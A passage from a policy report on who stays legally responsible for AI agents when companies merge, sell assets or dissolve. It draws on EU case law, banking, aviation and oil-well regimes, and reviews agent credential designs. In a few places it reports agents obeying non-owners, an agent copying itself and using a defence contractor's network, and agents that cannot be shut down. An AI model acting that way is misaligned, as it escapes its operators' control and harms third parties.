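The directive does not cover financial loss or discrimination in any member state. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament was split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

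### Fines after a merger

In February 2011 Portuguese labour inspectors found that a retailer called Good and Cheap had broken rules on working hours and rest. A week later the company and its buyer, Modelo Continente, registered a draft plan to merge. The merger took effect on 31 March, and Good and Cheap ceased to exist. The inspectors notified Good and Cheap of their reports on 4 April, four days after the merger, and the following year the authority fined Modelo Continente.

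In *Modelo Continente Hipermercados SA v Autoridade para as Condições de Trabalho* (2015), the Court of Justice of the EU held that the surviving company in a merger must pay a fine imposed after the merger for offences the other company committed before it. The EU's merger rules transfer "all the assets and liabilities" of the company that disappears. Everyone who addressed the point agreed that this covers fines imposed before the merger. Modelo Continente objected that it had not committed the offences, and the German government agreed with it that the rules do not cover fines imposed afterwards. The court replied that the liability would otherwise vanish, and companies could use mergers to escape the consequences of their offences.

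Modelo Continente also argued that its shareholders and creditors could not have judged what the merger would cost them. The court answered that a buyer can carry out a detailed audit beforehand and demand disclosure and warranties in the contract. A court is therefore unlikely to excuse a buyer from a fine for an AI agent's actions if the buyer did not check for agents before the merger.

The ruling should apply well beyond working hours, including to fines for breaches of data protection law or the AI Act, because it interprets the word "liabilities" in a general law on mergers and current EU company law contains the same rule. The European Court of Human Rights took a compatible view in *Carrefour France v. France* in 2019. A French company had to pay a fine under the commercial code for the acts of a subsidiary it had absorbed, and the court stressed that the subsidiary's business had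 continued.

However, the judgment concerns administrative fines, not criminal punishment, and it depends on the old company legally ceasing to exist through a merger. After a share sale, the old company still exists and can pay its own fines. The merger rules do not transfer the seller's fines to the buyer in an asset sale.

### Economic continuity after the Finnish asphalt cartel

Competition law goes further. Between 1994 and 2002, companies in Finland ran a cartel that fixed prices and divided up contracts for asphalt. The city of Vantaa, which had bought asphalt work from one of them, sued for what it had overpaid. By then some cartel members no longer existed, because other companies had bought all their shares, wound them up and carried on their business. Under Finnish law, only the legal entity that caused the damage was liable, unless someone had abused the company structure.

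In *Vantaan kaupunki v Skanska Industrial Solutions Oy and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice of the EU held that companies that had bought cartel members could be liable for damages. The EU treaty's ban on cartels applies to an "undertaking", which means an economic unit and not a particular legal entity. The unit remains liable after a reorganisation if the old and new businesses are economically the same. The court had long used this test for fines, and in this case extended it to damages. It added that undertakings could otherwise escape liability by changing their identity through restructurings or sales.

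*Skanska* resembles the continuity rules in some American states, but it applies throughout the EU, regardless of the type of product. Fasoula (2019), in *Extending the Principle of Economic Continuity to Private Enforcement of Competition Law*, calls it a "creeping harmonisation" of national civil law. She expects it to extend to abuse of a dominant position, the other main part of EU competition law, and warns that buyers will need longer and more complex checks.

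The *Skanska* ruling probably does not extend to AI law. The court began with the treaty's word "undertaking", while the AI Act and the product liability directive place their duties on a "natural or legal person". A claimant could still argue that companies would otherwise escape liability by restructuring, which is as true of AI vendors as of asphalt companies. But the court used that argument to support a conclusion it had already drawn from the treaty's wording. The buyers in *Skanska* had also owned the old companies before winding them up. A competitor that buys only assets from an unconnected seller has a stronger case against liability.

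The ruling could apply directly to an agent that breaks competition law. If the purchasing agent and other retailers' agents settled on common prices for school uniforms, a company that bought the retailer, dissolved it and kept its shops could have to compensate overcharged customers.

### The purchasing agent in a European takeover

Suppose the shops are in Germany and the platform vendor is American. In early 2028 a German competitor takes over the shops and the purchasing agent. That June the competitor's personnel department finds that the agent reads documents well, and has it also sort applications for jobs in the shops. The vendor closes in 2029.

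| Duty or claim | What happens | Who holds it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of the deployer | Move with the use of the agent | The competitor |
| Fine for the retailer's earlier conduct, after a merger | Moves | The competitor |
| The same fine, after an asset sale | Stays behind | The retailer, then nobody once it has dissolved |
| Duties of the provider for the job-sorting agent | Start in June 2028 | The competitor |
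| Ten years of keeping documents for that agent | Start in June 2028 | The competitor |
| Ten-year limit on injury claims | Restarts if the change is substantial | Depends on which part of the agent was defective |
| Injury claims over the vendor's original software | Lose their main defendant in 2029 | Perhaps nobody |
| Reporting that the stock-buying agent has changed hands | Never arises | Nobody |

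By using the agent for job applications, a high-risk purpose, the personnel department has unknowingly made the competitor a provider, with a duty to assess, document and register the agent. The competitor needs technical information from the vendor to do this, but the vendor's terms may have ruled out high-risk uses, and after 2029 there will be nobody left to ask. The sensible course is to stop using the agent for job applications and buy a system designed for them. Rejected applicants who suspect discrimination would have to rely on equality law in any case, because the product liability directive does not cover their claims.

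A customer injured in 2030 by drain cleaner that the agent ordered might sue the competitor as a manufacturer, because it modified the agent. But the directive excuses a company that can prove the defect lay in a part its modification did not affect, and the competitor's modification was for sorting job applications, which is unrelated to ordering cleaning products. The vendor that made the purchasing part no longer exists. The customer can still sue the competitor for putting the product in its washrooms, but she would probably have to prove that it was careless.

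The last row of the table applies even if everyone follows the law. As long as the agent only buys stock, neither company has to tell an authority that the agent has a new operator, and no EU database has an entry to correct. A supplier that wants to know who is behind an order has to ask the shops, the bank or the vendor, who may not know.

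## How other regulated industries keep a responsible party in place

Regulators of banks, aircraft and oil wells have long had to deal with managers who leave and companies that disappear. British banking rules make a named person responsible, while European aviation rules assign responsibility to the company that holds the approval for an aircraft's design. American rules for oil and gas wells require operators to put up money in advance. The maker of one retinal implant had no comparable duty to keep supporting it, and users lost that support when the company ran short of money.

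### Named managers in British banks

Britain introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, after the financial crisis, and had extended it across the financial sector by 2019. A firm needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to a senior management role. The firm also writes a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager, setting out which parts of the business that person answers for. If something goes wrong, the regulators can look up who was in charge and fine that person, as they did with TSB's former chief information officer. The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could still do serious harm. The firm itself must check every year that they are fit for their jobs.

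The most useful rule for AI agents is the handover rule in *SYSC 25.9 Handover procedures and material*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook. When a senior manager starts a job, the firm must take all reasonable steps to give them, and anyone who supervises them, the information they could reasonably expect to need. The rule also applies when an existing manager's responsibilities change, so a reorganisation triggers it even if nobody leaves. The firm must have a policy on how it does this and keep records of the steps it took.

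Under the guidance that goes with the rule, the firm should tell the new manager about any unresolved or possible breaches of the rules, any concerns regulators have raised, and which problems to deal with first. The material should include "judgement and opinion, not just facts and figures". The previous manager should contribute what he or she knows, perhaps in a handover certificate, though the FCA accepts that this will sometimes be impractical.

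Under such a rule, the chief operating officer who inherited the purchasing agent would have received more than an automatic email. The purchasing manager would have told him why the agent never buys the cheapest pyjamas, and whether she thought $50,000 a week was still a sensible limit.

Firms used to send regulators a new statement of responsibilities whenever one changed. Since April 2026, under the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026), they have had up to six months to do so, and if a statement has changed several times they need to send only the latest version. Suppose a bank gives its technology chief responsibility for payments in January and moves payments to someone else in April. The bank may never have to send the regulator the version that named the technology chief, but it must keep that version, so an investigator could ask for it later. Some respondents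 to the consultation warned of missed deadlines and mismatched records, and preferred to keep reporting each change.

A firm can let someone without approval fill a senior role when the usual manager is unexpectedly absent. It used to have 12 weeks to get a replacement approved, but now it only has to apply within 12 weeks, and the stand-in can carry on until the regulator decides. The regulator legally has three months to decide, so an unapproved person could run a department for almost six months, though the conduct rules for senior managers would still apply to them. The FCA was stricter about keeping departures up to date in its public directory of other financial staff. Firms have 20 working days to report most changes but only seven to report that someone has left, because an outdated entry makes fraud easier.

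The government wants to loosen the regime further. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) announced that the government would repeal the statutory rules on statements of responsibilities, leave the regulators to write their own, and let firms simply notify the regulators of some senior appointments. In October 2026 the regulators proposed ending formal certification for about 139,000 people, which the FCA expects to save firms £229.9 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that firms will approve unsuitable people if they vet some of their own senior managers.

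It is hard to tell how well the regime has worked. The Treasury relied largely on 58 consultation responses, many from firms and trade associations that would benefit from lighter rules. Several firms complained that personal accountability puts off candidates from abroad, particularly Americans. That is a drawback, but it also suggests that people take the liability seriously before they accept the job.

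### Aircraft that lose their certificate holder

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design and covers every aircraft built to that design. In the EU, the company that holds the certificate has duties for as long as the aircraft fly. If a design fault makes them unsafe, the holder must investigate it, report it to the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and supply a correction. The holder may transfer the certificate only to someone who has shown they can do this work. By contrast, a buyer of the retailer's purchasing agent does not have to show that it understands the agent.

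According to EASA, an aircraft becomes an "orphan" if the holder of its type certificate ceases to exist, stops meeting its obligations or surrenders the certificate. The type certificate then becomes invalid, since nobody is left to carry out the holder's duties. A company can therefore lawfully stop supporting an old design by surrendering its certificate. Much of the burden falls on the aircraft's owners, because an orphan can't have an ordinary certificate of airworthiness.

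Europe used to be more lenient with orphan designs. EASA wrote special specifications for some of them, which let existing aircraft keep flying under a restricted certificate. EASA's *Specific Airworthiness Specifications* explains that a 2018 law ended the use of these specifications for approving designs. The agency has issued none since September 2018, but the old ones remain valid. The Gardan Horizon, a French four-seater, and the Beagle Pup are among the types that depend on them, according to FLYER's *EASA reconsiders policy on 'orphan' aircraft*.

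EASA's guidance is inconsistent about aircraft that become orphans today. In an answer last updated in January 2024, EASA states that they "will no longer be allowed to be operated", but its page on the specifications leaves open the possibility of a permit to fly if the agency has approved the design. An owner would have to ask EASA which applies.

Evidence on whether orphan aircraft are dangerous is limited. EASA's *How to move an orphan aircraft from Restricted Certificate of Airworthiness* cites incident data held by the French aviation authority, which suggest no current safety risk in moving such aircraft from a restricted certificate to a permit to fly. The aircraft in both groups lack a certificate holder, so the data cannot show that an aircraft is as safe without one. They do give some support to owners who think a complete ban is too strict for simple old aircraft.

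### Bonds for oil and gas wells

When an oil well stops producing, the operator has to plug it and restore the land, but by then the well earns nothing and the operator may be bankrupt. Regulators therefore ask for financial security in advance, usually a bond. The operator either deposits money or pays a surety company to guarantee the work. If the operator disappears, the regulator uses the bond to pay for the clean-up.

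The bond has to be large enough to pay for the cleanup, and on American federal land it usually has not been. *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that bonds held by the Bureau of Land Management averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, down slightly from $2,207 ten years earlier. Petroleum News reports that GAO put the cost of cleaning up a well at $20,000 in a low-cost case and $145,000 in a high-cost one. The average bond would have covered about a tenth of the lower figure, and fewer than 1 per cent of bonds would have covered the higher one.

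A bond that small also gives the operator little reason to plug the well because, as GAO pointed out, plugging it costs more than the operator would get back from the bond. The bureau identified 89 newly orphaned wells between July 2017 and April 2019.

The minimum bond amounts dated from the 1950s and 1960s, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026), a group that campaigns against wasteful public spending. A company could cover all its wells on one lease for $10,000, all its federal wells in a state for $25,000, or all its federal wells in the country for $150,000. The group cites the bureau's finding that the average nationwide bond covered 295 wells, or $671 per well.

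In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management raised its minimum bonds to $150,000 for a single lease and $500,000 for a state, and abolished nationwide bonds. It gave operators time to increase their existing bonds, and later extended the deadline for statewide bonds from June 2026 to June 2027, the same as for lease bonds. The bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026), published in June 2026, proposes going back to the old minimums. If the bureau does this before the deadline, many operators will never have to provide the larger bonds.

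The bureau argues that large bonds tie up money that companies could spend on drilling, and that small operators often cannot get them at a reasonable price. It concedes that lower minimums could weaken the incentive to clean up. Its answer is to review bonds regularly and demand more from risky companies. For example, an operator with more than half its wells idle must provide a bond for the full cleanup cost. The reviews take place every five years, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the US government. They could work if they were frequent and strict, but an operator can go from healthy to bankrupt in much less than five years. The bureau also already had the power to increase individual bonds during the decade in which the average fell.

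Companies can avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it. Julie Range of Commission Shift, a Texas oil and gas reform group, describes the pattern in Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow*. Well-funded companies drill wells and sell them as they age to smaller and smaller companies, some of which go out of business without plugging them. Texas also lets operators postpone plugging indefinitely. The state now has more than 12,000 orphaned wells.

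Each of these sales may make commercial sense, since a small company with low overheads can profit from a well that a large one would close. But the well's income falls every year while the cost of plugging it doesn't, so the last buyer has the largest bill relative to its means. The public often pays instead. IEEFA, an energy research institute, calculates that Texas spent $575 million between 1984 and March 2026 to plug 47,757 orphaned wells. Congress has provided another $4.677 billion for orphaned wells nationwide, according to the Department of the Interior's *Orphaned Wells Program FY 2025 Annual Report* (2025).

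The gap is wider offshore. Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO* reports that the Interior Department holds about $3.5 billion in bonds against possible closure costs of $40 billion to $70 billion. Taxpayers would not have to cover the whole difference, because many offshore operators are large companies that can afford the work. The department can also pursue former leaseholders for the cost of closing wells from their time on the lease. That liability gives a seller a reason to care whether the buyer can pay, which a small bond does not do.

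### Second Sight's retinal implants

The Argus II, made by the American company Second Sight, gave some vision to people blinded by an inherited eye disease. It combined an implant in the eye with an external unit that processed video. More than 350 people worldwide have received the company's implants.

Second Sight discontinued the product in 2019 to concentrate on Orion, a brain implant, but assured patients that it would keep supporting them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software*, drawing on an investigation by the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the company then almost collapsed and auctioned most of its physical assets without telling patients. When one user's video unit shattered in November 2020, he had to appeal to the public to find a refurbished one. By early 2022 the company had stopped repairing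 the implants, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*. It had a limited stock of external parts and offered "virtual support" to patients' doctors.

In 2022 Second Sight, which had sold the Argus II, merged with Nano Precision Medical, a developer of drug-releasing implants, and changed its name to Vivani Medical. It had about $55 million in cash, according to Medical Design & Development's *Second Sight Completes Merger with Nano Precision*, but planned to spend it on developing its products, chiefly a diabetes treatment. The Foundation Fighting Blindness' *Second Sight Agrees to Merger to Maintain Retinal and Cortical Prostheses Programs* (2022) reported that it planned only "limited continued support" for Argus II users. The company still existed and had money, and users could complain to it, but it had no duty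 to provide the repairs they needed.

The technology is now changing hands again. Vivani put its vision business into a subsidiary, Cortigent, and tried and failed to take it public or spin it off (Koff, 2026, *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home*). In August 2026 Vivani agreed to merge Cortigent with ClearOne, a listed company that had sold its conferencing business and ended 2025 with $220,000 in available cash. Cortigent's auditors had expressed substantial doubt about whether it could stay in business. The companies plan to raise $10 million to $15 million, and Koff expects most of the money to go towards developing Orion and preparing to test it. He considers the deal logical for all the companies.

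A legal duty to keep repairing the Argus II might not have helped in 2020, when Second Sight could barely pay its staff. But the company could have afforded to meet cheaper duties, such as warning users before the auction, offering them the spare parts first and giving their hospitals the repair manuals.

### When the checks happen

| Arrangement | What it binds | When someone checks | How companies avoid it |
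|---|---|---|---|
| Senior managers | A named person | Before the appointment; later changes within six months | Outdated statements and long temporary cover |
| Type certificate | A company able to support the design | At transfer, and for as long as the company holds the certificate | Surrender |
| Well bond | Money | Before drilling, then every few years | Small bonds for many wells, delay, and sale to a weak company |
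| Argus II | Nothing, as far as continued support is concerned | Never | They don't need to |

Aviation has the strictest response when the responsible party disappears. An orphan aircraft, one whose certificate no longer has a holder, loses its ordinary permission to fly, so its owner has a strong reason to find a new holder or to object before the old one gives up the certificate. By contrast, a bank stays open when a senior manager leaves, and an orphaned well may leak for years before the state plugs it.

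### What would suit software that companies copy by the thousand

A company can create an AI agent in minutes and run thousands of copies, so requiring an official to examine each agent would be far too slow. Type certificates avoid this problem because one certificate covers every aircraft of the same design. A similar rule could cover every agent on a vendor's platform. If the vendor dissolved, the agents would have to stop after a short grace period unless another company had shown that it could support the platform.

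The comparison with aircraft is weaker for the agents themselves. Aircraft of one type are nearly identical, but each customer writes its own instructions for an agent, so the platform vendor cannot answer for everything its customers' agents do, and the retailer would still have to answer for the purchasing agent's orders. Grounding an aircraft is also safer than stopping an agent that the shops depend on, so during the grace period the purchasing agent could keep ordering basic stock, up to perhaps $10,000 a week, while staff prepared to order by hand. Finally, an aircraft needs a pilot, who can lose a licence for flying it illegally, but an agent will keep running after its permission lapses unless someone cuts off its access.

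The British handover rule would be easier to copy, and a company can adopt it without waiting for a regulator. An agent that can spend money should have its own handover note, which includes the departing manager's opinions as well as the facts. One note would be enough for 3,000 agents that summarise meetings. Prior approval by a regulator would not suit agents, because staff create and change them too often. Naming one senior person for all of a company's agents would be easy but would achieve little if that person had never heard of most of them. The FCA looks for the most senior person who actually manages an area. For the purchasing agent, that would be the head of purchasing, not the head of IT.

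Bonds are harder to adapt. Plugging a well is expensive, but switching off an agent costs almost nothing, so an agent's bond would have to cover harm the agent had already done. For the purchasing agent, that harm would include unpaid bills, which can at least be estimated. The agent can spend $50,000 a week and its suppliers give 90 days' credit, so the retailer could owe them about $640,000 at any time. A bond of that size would protect the suppliers even if the retailer dissolved, but a small retailer would object to the cost, as small oil companies do. The suppliers could get much of the same protection by cutting their credit period to 14 days, which would reduce the possible debt to $100,000. A flat bond for each company would repeat the mistake of the $25,000 statewide bond, because a company with 5,000 agents would put up no more than a company with five.

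A cheaper option for lawmakers is to copy the offshore rule on former leaseholders. A company that sold an agent would remain liable for the agent's actions until a buyer able to pay had accepted responsibility. This would cost nothing for the thousands of agents that never cause harm, and it would discourage companies from passing troublesome agents to a subsidiary with no money. It would not help if the seller had dissolved as well.

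Argus II users were not protected by a duty to keep their devices running. Such a duty would make sense for only a few AI agents, such as one that adjusts a patient's medication. The retailer, for example, can replace its purchasing agent with another product or with people.

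## Tying an agent's credentials to a legal entity

When the retailer's purchasing agent sends an order, the supplier sees a portal account and an email address, but not which company will pay. A stronger credential would name the responsible company, be signed by someone authorised to act for it, and stop working when that company is no longer responsible for the agent.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and found few documented deployments that reliably let people trace an agent's actions to a human, limit them to what that human delegated, and contest them afterwards. Microsoft Entra lets a retailer link an agent to a person as its sponsor, but a supplier cannot look in the retailer's directory to see who that is.

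### Company identifiers

Many companies already have a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which is a suitable name to put on a credential. The LEI is a 20-character code that identifies one company, or other legal body, worldwide. Governments backed it after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks and regulators struggled to work out which Lehman Brothers companies owed what to whom. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit based in Switzerland, oversees the organisations that issue the codes. An issuer checks the company's name, address and registration number against an official business register, and anyone can look up the result for free. The record may also name the company's parent.

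The code belongs to the legal entity, not to its business. After a share sale, the retailer keeps its code and only the entry for its parent changes. After a statutory merger, the issuer marks the retailer's record inactive and adds the surviving company's code, so a supplier with an old invoice can identify that company. If the retailer dissolves, the issuer retires the code, and no other company can reuse it. After an asset sale to the competitor, both companies keep their own codes, and neither record shows that the shops, or the agent, have changed hands.

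Someone also has to report the changes. A company must confirm its details and pay a fee every year, or the issuer marks its code as lapsed. In the early 2020s roughly a third of all codes had lapsed. Most of those companies had probably not disappeared. Many had bought a code because a bank or regulator wanted one for a particular trade, and saw no reason to pay again once the trade was done. But an outsider can't tell from a lapsed record whether a company has merged or only skipped the fee. A registry of agents could go out of date even faster, because staff can create an agent in minutes and forget it within a year.

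An LEI is also only a public reference number, so anyone can type the retailer's code into an email. GLEIF's digital version, the verifiable LEI or vLEI, adds a chain of signatures:

1. GLEIF approves an issuer.
2. The issuer checks that the retailer has a current LEI and that the people applying really represent it, then signs a credential for the company.
3. On the retailer's authority, the purchasing manager gets a credential that states her role.
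4. She signs a mandate that lets the agent order up to $50,000 a week.

GLEIF designed the role credentials for people, so the agent's mandate extends the scheme. A supplier's software could check each signature back to GLEIF without anyone phoning the retailer. GLEIF's rules tie the company's credential to a current LEI, so a lapsed LEI or the company's dissolution should lead the issuer to revoke the credential.

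The chain could also help when the purchasing manager leaves. The retailer would revoke her role credential, which would also invalidate the mandate she signed. The agent would stop until somebody else signed, which is inconvenient but safer than letting it run with nobody in charge. This works only if suppliers check the chain with every order. A supplier that checks only when it opens the account would go on accepting orders for years.

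An LEI identifies a legal entity, not the agent itself. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information for people who deal with it. An investigator could then find out which system was involved in an incident, but not necessarily which company answers for it. More recent proposals try to settle that when the agent is registered.

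### AULA: a mandate that runs out

Blycha and colleagues set out the most detailed of these proposals, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), in November 2026. Each agent has a record in an independent agent registry that ties the agent to an identified legal person, which can be a company. The record comes with a founding document, which Blycha and colleagues compare to a birth certificate, stating who owns the agent and how it was created. A separate mandate sets out what the agent may do, whom it must ask and how to shut it down. The responsible company signs the mandate, and the agent is not a party to it.

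The record also holds a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's software and state. If a vendor swapped the model behind the purchasing agent, the agent might no longer match the fingerprint. How strict this test is depends on whether the registration specified a fixed model, allowed a series of versions, or relied only on the vendor's word.

Separate software, the "legal interlock", checks each act against the mandate before the act takes effect. It can allow the act, refuse it, send it to a responsible person, or pass it to the service that keeps the agent's full legal record. It would allow an ordinary order for $4,000 of socks but send an order for own-brand coats to the purchasing manager, as long as somebody had written that rule into the mandate as well as the agent's instructions. The record and the interlock have to sit outside the model because an agent may obey the wrong person.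 *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents in a two-week laboratory study complied with people who were not their owners.

The agent presents a signed credential, and the supplier's own software checks it against the registry's public record or a stored copy of it. The software confirms that the agent is registered, that the credential hasn't expired and that no revocation has been recorded. If the retailer revokes the agent's authority, the service holding the legal record notifies suppliers that use the system. A supplier that misses the notice will still stop accepting the credential when it expires.

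The expiry date therefore limits the damage from a failed revocation. After the retailer revoked its authority, the purchasing agent could still spend about $50,000 if its credentials last a week, or $2.6 million if they last a year. The retailer may still be bound by those orders, since apparent authority can protect suppliers who had no notice of the revocation.

### Calling home

Under AULA, an agent whose ownership is ambiguous cannot be registered. If a registered agent later loses its company, it will lose its authority when its credential expires or when it fails to "call home" as often as its mandate requires. Calling home means contacting the service that keeps the agent's legal record. Blycha and colleagues give the example of an agent that must call home five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and must buy none if it gets no answer.

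Unlike an inactivity check, this would catch an orphaned agent that is still active, such as the purchasing agent. But it could fail if a server answers the calls automatically. Suppose the retailer dissolves with ten months left on its prepaid subscription, and the vendor's server keeps replying to each call. The agent would keep its authority for those ten months even though the retailer no longer existed. To prevent this, the answering service would have to check the business register, and a person would have to confirm periodically that the company still wanted the agent to run.

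When an agent is transferred, the parties sign a record of the transfer and the registry logs it. A change in the company's legal status can also trigger a revocation. After an asset sale that listed the purchasing agent, the retailer and the competitor would sign the transfer, and the competitor would sign its own mandate. After a share sale, the legal person on record stays the same, so the mandate can remain in force even if everyone who understood it has left. The retailer would still have to update the name of the person who receives the agent's questions.

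It is too early to say how well any of this works. Blycha and colleagues call their statements that AULA prevents certain failures "design claims", which still need a formal specification and an account of how attackers might bypass them. A supercomputing centre is running simulations to compare the harm agents do under AULA and under existing controls, but it has not published the results. The protocol that agents would use to show their authority also lacks a detailed technical specification. A company can adopt the two most useful ideas, short-lived credentials and a required call home, without waiting for the rest.

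### OpenAgenet and the seller that no longer exists

*OpenAgenet* (Xu, 2026), another proposal from November 2026, focuses on who controls an agent's identity. It gives each agent a decentralised identifier, a lasting name that a company controls with a cryptographic key instead of an account at one platform. A registrar checks that the applicant holds the key. A central service, the Root platform, then checks the registration again and publishes a signed record of it. Search services copy the record so that others can find the agent, and a company verifies the record before dealing with the agent.

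To transfer an agent, the old controller authorises the change, the new controller confirms it, and the registry verifies both before changing the record. Requiring authorisation stops a competitor from taking over an agent it has no right to, and requiring confirmation stops a seller from transferring a troublesome agent to a company that doesn't know about it. In an orderly asset sale, the retailer and the competitor could complete these steps on the day of closing. After a statutory merger, the surviving company takes over the retailer's rights and, if it could find the key, could authorise the change itself.

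The rule causes a problem when the seller has already dissolved. Suppose the retailer sells its shops in January without listing the purchasing agent and dissolves in June, and the competitor discovers the agent in August. If the key was on a laptop that the retailer threw away, nobody can give the old controller's authorisation. Although the competitor is willing to accept responsibility, the record will still name a company that no longer exists.

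The outcome could be worse if the key survived. A contractor who once worked for the retailer might still have a copy and could use it to authorise a transfer to anyone. The signature would be technically valid, although the contractor had no right to sign and the retailer no longer existed. The rule would then allow the contractor's transfer, even though it had blocked a buyer with a good reason.

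A registry can avoid both results by checking the business register as well as the key. When a company files to dissolve, the registry should suspend transfers that rely on the company's key alone. A liquidator, the person who winds up the company's affairs, could sign transfers instead. After the company is dissolved, a court may be able to appoint someone to act for it, as Delaware's courts can. In England, a dissolved company's remaining property generally passes to the Crown, which seems unlikely to take over running a purchasing agent.

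For most agents, it is simpler for the competitor to set up a new agent, register it in its own name and tell the suppliers about it. The bank and the other services that issued the old agent's credentials should then cancel them. The competitor loses the old agent's trading record, but it doesn't have to establish who owned the agent in August. Ideally, the retailer's directors would sign either a transfer or a shutdown order for every agent before filing to dissolve.

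Xu describes OpenAgenet as an evolving design rather than a finished internet standard, and lists coordination between several Root platforms as unfinished work. If companies in different countries relied on different platforms, a transfer between them would need rules that are not yet settled.

### A company for each agent

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts from a harder case, in which a man asks an AI agent to speed up his home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, which work with other companies' agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents have since vanished, and nobody can tell which one was responsible or how many there were.

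Two kinds of identity might matter in law. "Thin" identity connects an act to a human who can answer for it, which is what a supplier with an unpaid invoice needs. "Thick" identity picks out a lasting agent with consistent goals, which the law could influence directly by taking away its money.

Their solution to both is the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It can hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Each of its actions must carry the company's unique digital certificate, and the law would not treat an action without one as the company's. The owners give the certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on narrower permissions to other agents. The law would require the owners to be identifiable humans, so anyone who received an order could trace it to the company and then to its owners.

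Suppose the retailer puts its purchasing agent into a company called ShopBuyer, which has its own bank account and signs its own contracts with suppliers. The retailer may have thousands of shareholders, so a workable law would have to say which humans count as ShopBuyer's owners. But the arrangement helps in a sale, because a subsidiary is harder to overlook than a software subscription, and a buyer of ShopBuyer's shares gets the agent together with its contracts, debts and records.

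### When the agent's company has no money

If the retailer sold its shares in ShopBuyer, the debts would stay with ShopBuyer and the retailer would not be responsible for them. This could encourage owners to do what oil companies in Texas have done, selling ageing wells to smaller and smaller firms. ShopBuyer's certificate would still work and the registry would correctly show its new owner, but that owner might have no money to put into it.

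An owner could also empty the company before selling it. Suppose ShopBuyer has $700,000 in the bank and owes its suppliers $640,000. The retailer pays itself a $650,000 dividend and sells the shares a week later. Creditors can ask a court to reverse a payment like this, but they have to discover it first and then win the case. A certificate on each order does not help them, because they already know which company placed the order.

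ShopBuyer might be short of money without anyone acting dishonestly. If the retailer gives it only enough for one week's orders, it has $50,000 to cover as much as $640,000 of unpaid invoices, or about eight cents on the dollar. Courts can make owners pay a company's debts when they abuse its separate legal identity, but underfunding the company is often not enough. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi alleged that its owner had split his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to make the owner pay on those facts alone, although it let the pedestrian file a stronger complaint.

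Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm. They also expect the threat of losing money to discipline the AI managers. Agents need money and computing power to achieve anything, so the managers should guard the company's assets, and badly run A-corps should run out of money and "die". That may improve behaviour across many companies over time. But a company with no assets has nothing to lose from a lawsuit, and its creditors still go unpaid when it shuts down.

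Suppliers that deal with a retailer's purchasing agent can currently sue the retailer, which owns shops and stock. A separate company for the agent would make them worse off unless the retailer guaranteed that company's debts. A law that created A-corps would need to require enough capital, insurance or a guarantee from the parent. Kevin Werbach's *Agents, Inc.* (2026) offers one model. As Blycha and colleagues summarise it, basic registration gives an agent an identifier, standard registration also records its function and the responsible deployer, and full registration adds a surety bond.

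The designs respond differently to the same changes at the retailer. Several entries below are inferences from their general rules.

| Change at the retailer | LEI and vLEI | AULA | OpenAgenet | A-corp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share sale | Same code, new parent | Same company on the record | No transfer needed | Retailer still holds the shares |
| Statutory merger | Old code points to the survivor | Survivor signs a new mandate | Survivor authorises, if it has the key | Survivor holds the shares |
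| Asset sale that lists the agent | No link from seller to buyer | Both sign a transfer | Works as intended | Buyer takes the shares, with the debts |
| Dissolution without a transfer | Code retired, vLEI revoked | Authority runs out | Record stuck until someone can lawfully sign | Agent's company needs a new owner |

AULA gives the best result in the last row because it doesn't need anyone to notice the problem. The others rely on an issuer, a liquidator or a new owner to act.

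### Agents with no owner to find

All these designs assume that a company or person is responsible for the agent at the start. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers cases where there is none, such as an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. It draws on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim if the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court might similarly seize an agent's operating money or "arrest" its software, without anyone having to decide whether the agent is conscious.

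The comparison with a ship is useful for an agent that has its own money, but less so for the purchasing agent, which spends the retailer's money and runs on subscription software. A court could order the vendor to switch the agent off, but the agent owns nothing that could be sold for the suppliers' benefit. A ship also has to enter a port eventually, where a court can reach it, and the closest equivalent for most agents is a bank.

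Some agents already operate without banks. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024 whose agents run on a blockchain, hold their own digital wallets and create successor agents. A blockchain is a shared record kept by thousands of computers, and some are built so that no single party can shut down a program that runs on them. If an agent on such a blockchain runs out of money, it only pauses, and anyone can restart it decades later by adding money to its wallet.

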